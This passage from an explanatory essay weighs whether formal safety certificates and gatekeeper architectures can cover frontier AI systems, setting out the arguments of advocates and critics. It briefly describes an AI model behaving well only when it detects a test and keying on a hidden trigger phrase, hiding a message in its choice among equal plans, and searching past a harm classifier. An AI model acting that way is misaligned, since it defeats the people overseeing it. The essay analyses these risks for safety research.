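2. Developers do not build frontier models to be certified, and systems that are easy to certify cannot compete with them.
3. The properties that matter most, such as never giving harmful advice, are not quadratic inequalities about a network's inputs and outputs.
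4. Semidefinite certificates will therefore remain a tool for small controllers and components.

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, thinks even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. He also objects to proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact.

LipNeXt, which has two billion parameters, is a partial counterexample, but only because its design is restricted. The objection about rounding also applies to it.

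In some tests, the relaxation became looser as networks grew, but Lan and colleagues got much better results on larger networks by changing the relaxation.

Advocates of proof also doubt that large neural networks can be verified directly. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro agreed that direct verification is unlikely to be practical for transformers. Tegmark and Omohundro had predicted that powerful verified programs "will generally not be neural networks", because language models' inner workings look too messy to verify easily. Ammann largely agrees that verifying model weights is intractable, and adds that the proposal never sought guarantees about large models themselves.

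They disagree more about whether verifiable systems can compete with ordinary machine learning. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that verified software can outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Restricted networks have a similar problem so far, since both LipNeXt and the transformer with a Lipschitz bound of 10 are far less accurate than unrestricted networks.

Omohundro, in a comment on Dickson's essay, replies that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary systems because they can design systems to be verifiable. He compares this with the halting problem, where no program can decide whether every other program will stop, but a programmer can still write a particular program that provably stops. He answers the claim that verification is impossible, but not the claim that it reduces performance.

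In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark suggests a legal ban on artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as the law bans selling medicines without them. Certifiable systems would then compete only with each other. He also describes a way to avoid verifying the network. In what he calls a toy example, an automated method extracted the algorithm that a network had learned for addition and turned it into ordinary code, which could then be proven correct for all numbers.

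### What a norm-ball guarantee says about harm

A norm-ball certificate compares the answers a network gives to nearby inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, we can verify only relations between inputs and outputs, while safety often depends on relations between inputs and outcomes. A Lipschitz bound doesn't depend on any facts about the world, so it can't establish what happens once someone acts on an answer.

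A norm-ball certificate can prove that a model gives the same answer to every prompt near a given one, even if that answer is dangerous. To rule out harmful advice, the certificate would need a mathematical definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that this is difficult because whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could instead require that the model never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to identify a large network's beliefs.

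One way around this is to use a trained classifier in place of the definition. Dalrymple and colleagues include specifications of this type, in which neural networks represent human concepts inside a logical formula. Suppose a classifier gives an answer's embedding a harm score of 0.2, and the limit is 0.5. If the classifier's Lipschitz constant is at most 10, the score stays below the limit for every change to the embedding smaller than 0.03.

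That is a valid semidefinite certificate, but it applies only to the classifier's score, which can be wrong. The problem gets worse if a capable system searches for answers with low scores, because it may find harmful ones. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once it becomes a target.

Deception is harder still. A model might behave well when it detects a test and differently when it doesn't. The cue could be a single phrase, and a Lipschitz bound treats that phrase like any other change of the same size.

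In the transformer with a bound of 10, embeddings have an RMS of at most 1, so two texts of equal length differ by at most 2 in the norm that the bound uses. By the earlier calculation, a change of that size could shrink the gap between two next-token scores by up to about 6,300, but a token that is 20 times as likely as the runner-up leads by only 3. To guarantee that this lead survives every such change, the bound would have to be below about 0.005. A global bound that strict would rule out hidden triggers, but it would also make the model predict the same next token for every text of that length, regardless of what the text says.

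Misuse depends on what someone does with an answer. An explanation of how a virus spreads can help a nurse or an attacker, and the certificate has no variable for the reader's intentions. Ordinary software presents the same difficulty. One reply to Omohundro argues that a programmer may be able to prove that a program resists attack, but not that it will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. The proof would need to describe every system the program might affect.

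Dickson makes a similar point about misinformation. A chatbot's developer cannot know who will read an answer or where they will repost it, and even an authentic photograph can mislead out of context. Ammann does not dispute this for chatbots, and replies that formally specifying safety seems intractable for a domain as open as natural language.

### What it could say about a controller or a learned world model

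A physical controller outputs quantities such as torques or steering angles, so a gain limit restricts what the machine can do. The ellipsoid that Yin and colleagues certified for their pendulum completely specifies a safe region. Dalrymple and colleagues describe writing such specifications as routine in controller design and give examples such as avoiding collisions.

Dickson accepts that formal verification is useful but stresses that it may cover little of the physical risk. Engineers used it to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, so even a perfect proof about the code would not reduce the other 80%.

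A semidefinite certificate could also help with a learned world model. Suppose a network predicts a machine's next state with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ from any state, and its Lipschitz constant with respect to the state is at most $L$. If someone uses the network to predict $k$ steps ahead for a fixed series of commands, each step adds a new error and magnifies the old one by at most $L$. The total error is therefore at most

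$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}).$$

After 50 steps, the bound on the prediction error is about $10\varepsilon$ for $L = 0.9$, $50\varepsilon$ for $L = 1$ and $1{,}160\varepsilon$ for $L = 1.1$. A proven value of $L$ shows how far ahead the predictions remain useful.

Size may be less of an obstacle here. According to Ammann, a world model might contain neural networks, but they would be far smaller than the large models that safety researchers worry about. However, no certificate about the network can supply $\varepsilon$, because $\varepsilon$ depends on how the real machine behaves. This is the core of Hatfield-Dodds's objection that a world model only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

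Dalrymple and colleagues propose including the world model's uncertainty in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $p$ at each step, a policy proven safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-p)^n$. For a controller that acts 50 times a second, $p = 0.001$ guarantees only a 37% chance of safety over 20 seconds. A 99% guarantee for an hour would require $p$ below about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, which would be very hard to establish by testing.

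These numbers support Dickson's expectation that guarantees about the physical world will at best cover rough approximations over short periods. Ammann answers that short periods can be enough. Black-box simplex, a type of safety filter, checks only a few steps ahead. A monitor also compares the world model's predictions with what happens and switches to a safer mode when they diverge.

### The case that certificates can scale

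The more optimistic case does not require anyone to verify an existing frontier model:

1. Designers can choose architectures whose certificates hold by construction.
2. Certificates for the parts of a system can combine into a certificate for the whole.
3. A small verified part can limit what a large unverified part does.
4. In many valuable domains, engineers can define safety as a condition on measurable quantities.
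5. A certificate of manageable size can therefore cover a system that contains a frontier model.

Such architectures already exist, including LipNeXt and the sandwich layers, but so far they are less accurate. To combine certificates, Dalrymple and colleagues draw on earlier work by Sanjit Seshia and others on splitting the overall safety claim into smaller claims about components and proving each one separately. They acknowledge that some components have no formal specification of their own.

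Nobody can write down exactly which images show a pedestrian, but an engineer can specify how far a self-driving car must stay from obstacles. If the car needs 30 metres to stop and its camera network never overestimates a distance by more than 2 metres, it is enough to brake when the estimate falls to 32 metres. A semidefinite certificate could prove that small pixel changes in a given picture do not push the error past 2 metres. But no formula describes the set of all street scenes, so a certificate could not prove that the error stays within 2 metres in all of them.

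Combining certificates can also make the result very loose, as it did with Andric's bounds for TinyLlama.

The third premise has stronger support in control. A safety filter checks a network's commands, and its proof does not depend on the network's size. Omohundro calls such a checker a gatekeeper. The AI system may run any computation, but it must submit a proof with each solution, and the gatekeeper accepts only solutions with valid proofs. Checking a proof takes far less computation than finding one, as with semidefinite certificates.

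Even a correct solution could contain a hidden message, such as in the choice between several equally good plans. Ammann proposes also proving that the solution is unique. The AI system can then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. A critic of the reply asks how much economically valuable work has solutions that anyone could verify this way, and how anyone could model human psychology soundly enough to prove that an AI system will not exploit it.

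Ammann accepts that the approach works best where the science is well understood, as in electrical grids and supply chains, and is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. In a comment on the reply, Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates cite well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that guarantees are necessary. He adds that the two arguments often come from different advocates.

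### How a specification can shrink

The difficulty of proving safety depends on the chosen specification, as DNA synthesis shows. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that synthesis machines should not operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that the DNA itself is safe for humans, which he says would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells.

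Omohundro later said he meant a list of permitted sequences drawn up by a biosafety board. The machine would only have to prove that it cannot make anything else. Ammann suggests a more ambitious test of whether any protein in a virus could help it enter a human cell. It would not require simulating a body, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

A machine that follows a list is much easier to verify than one that judges whether DNA is dangerous, but the proof is only as good as the list. Proponents have raised the harder version themselves. Dalrymple and colleagues include the example of an AI agent that verifies whether a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set limit.

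### What "certifying a frontier model" means

Much of the disagreement arises because a certificate can apply to the network, to one of its answers, or to the system around it, and people don't always say which they mean.

| Object of the proof | Example | What determines the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The network itself | its next-token scores cannot change too fast | the whole network |
| One answer | a program it wrote has no buffer overflows | the program and its specification |
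| The system around it | its commands cannot make a machine unstable | the plant model and the fallback controller |

The sceptics are mostly right about the first row, and leading advocates agree with them about today's transformers. In the second row, the proof is about ordinary code, so semidefinite certificates add little unless the answer is itself a controller or a small network. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

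The optimistic case for semidefinite certificates is strongest in the third row, but the claim there is weaker than it may sound. The certificate would show that the system stays safe whatever the frontier model does, so it would provide no information about the model itself.

The word "guarantee" also causes confusion. Dickson reads the proposals as promising 0% failure rates for complex systems in the physical world. In a reply, Martinez Suñe points out that the 2024 proposal allows specifications that limit the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. Dickson's reading better fits Tegmark and Omohundro, who write about AI systems that provably cannot do certain things.

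### Disagreements about facts

Even if everyone used the same definitions, they would still disagree about, among other things, whether anyone can build a model of a complex system that is both sound and useful. Ammann argues that a model does not have to be exact. One that only puts an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature, for example, can still support a proof. In response, Hatfield-Dodds dismisses the idea that such bounds will be tight enough to be useful, and says he would love to see a demonstration project. The certificates for pendulums and cars show that useful bounds exist for simple machines, but they are little evidence about cells, economies or people.

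People also disagree about whether AI will make this work feasible in time. Dickson accepts that AI will help to find proofs but expects little help with modelling and specification before superintelligence, which would be too late. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme on the approach, and its recent decisions reflect the opposite expectation. Dalrymple, who then led the programme, said in an interview with ARIA (2025) that it had dropped a planned machine-learning project because he expected many of the capabilities the project was meant to develop to arrive soon anyway.

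The new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), says £18 million once intended for adapting AI models will instead help pay for modelling and verification tools. It also says timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, which weakens the hope that law will favour systems that carry proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity.

For systems with neural controllers, Ammann favours using trained neural networks as certificates. AI does the difficult search, and a small trusted program checks the result. A trained network can describe more complicated safe regions than the ellipsoids $x^\top Px \le 1$ that semidefinite programs usually find. But checking an ellipsoid's matrix inequality takes an eigenvalue computation, while checking a neural certificate means proving a property of a network over a whole region of states, which becomes hard as networks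 grow.

More capable AI could find the multipliers for semidefinite certificates faster, but to make the certificates less loose, it would have to invent better relaxations or more accurate architectures that are easy to certify.
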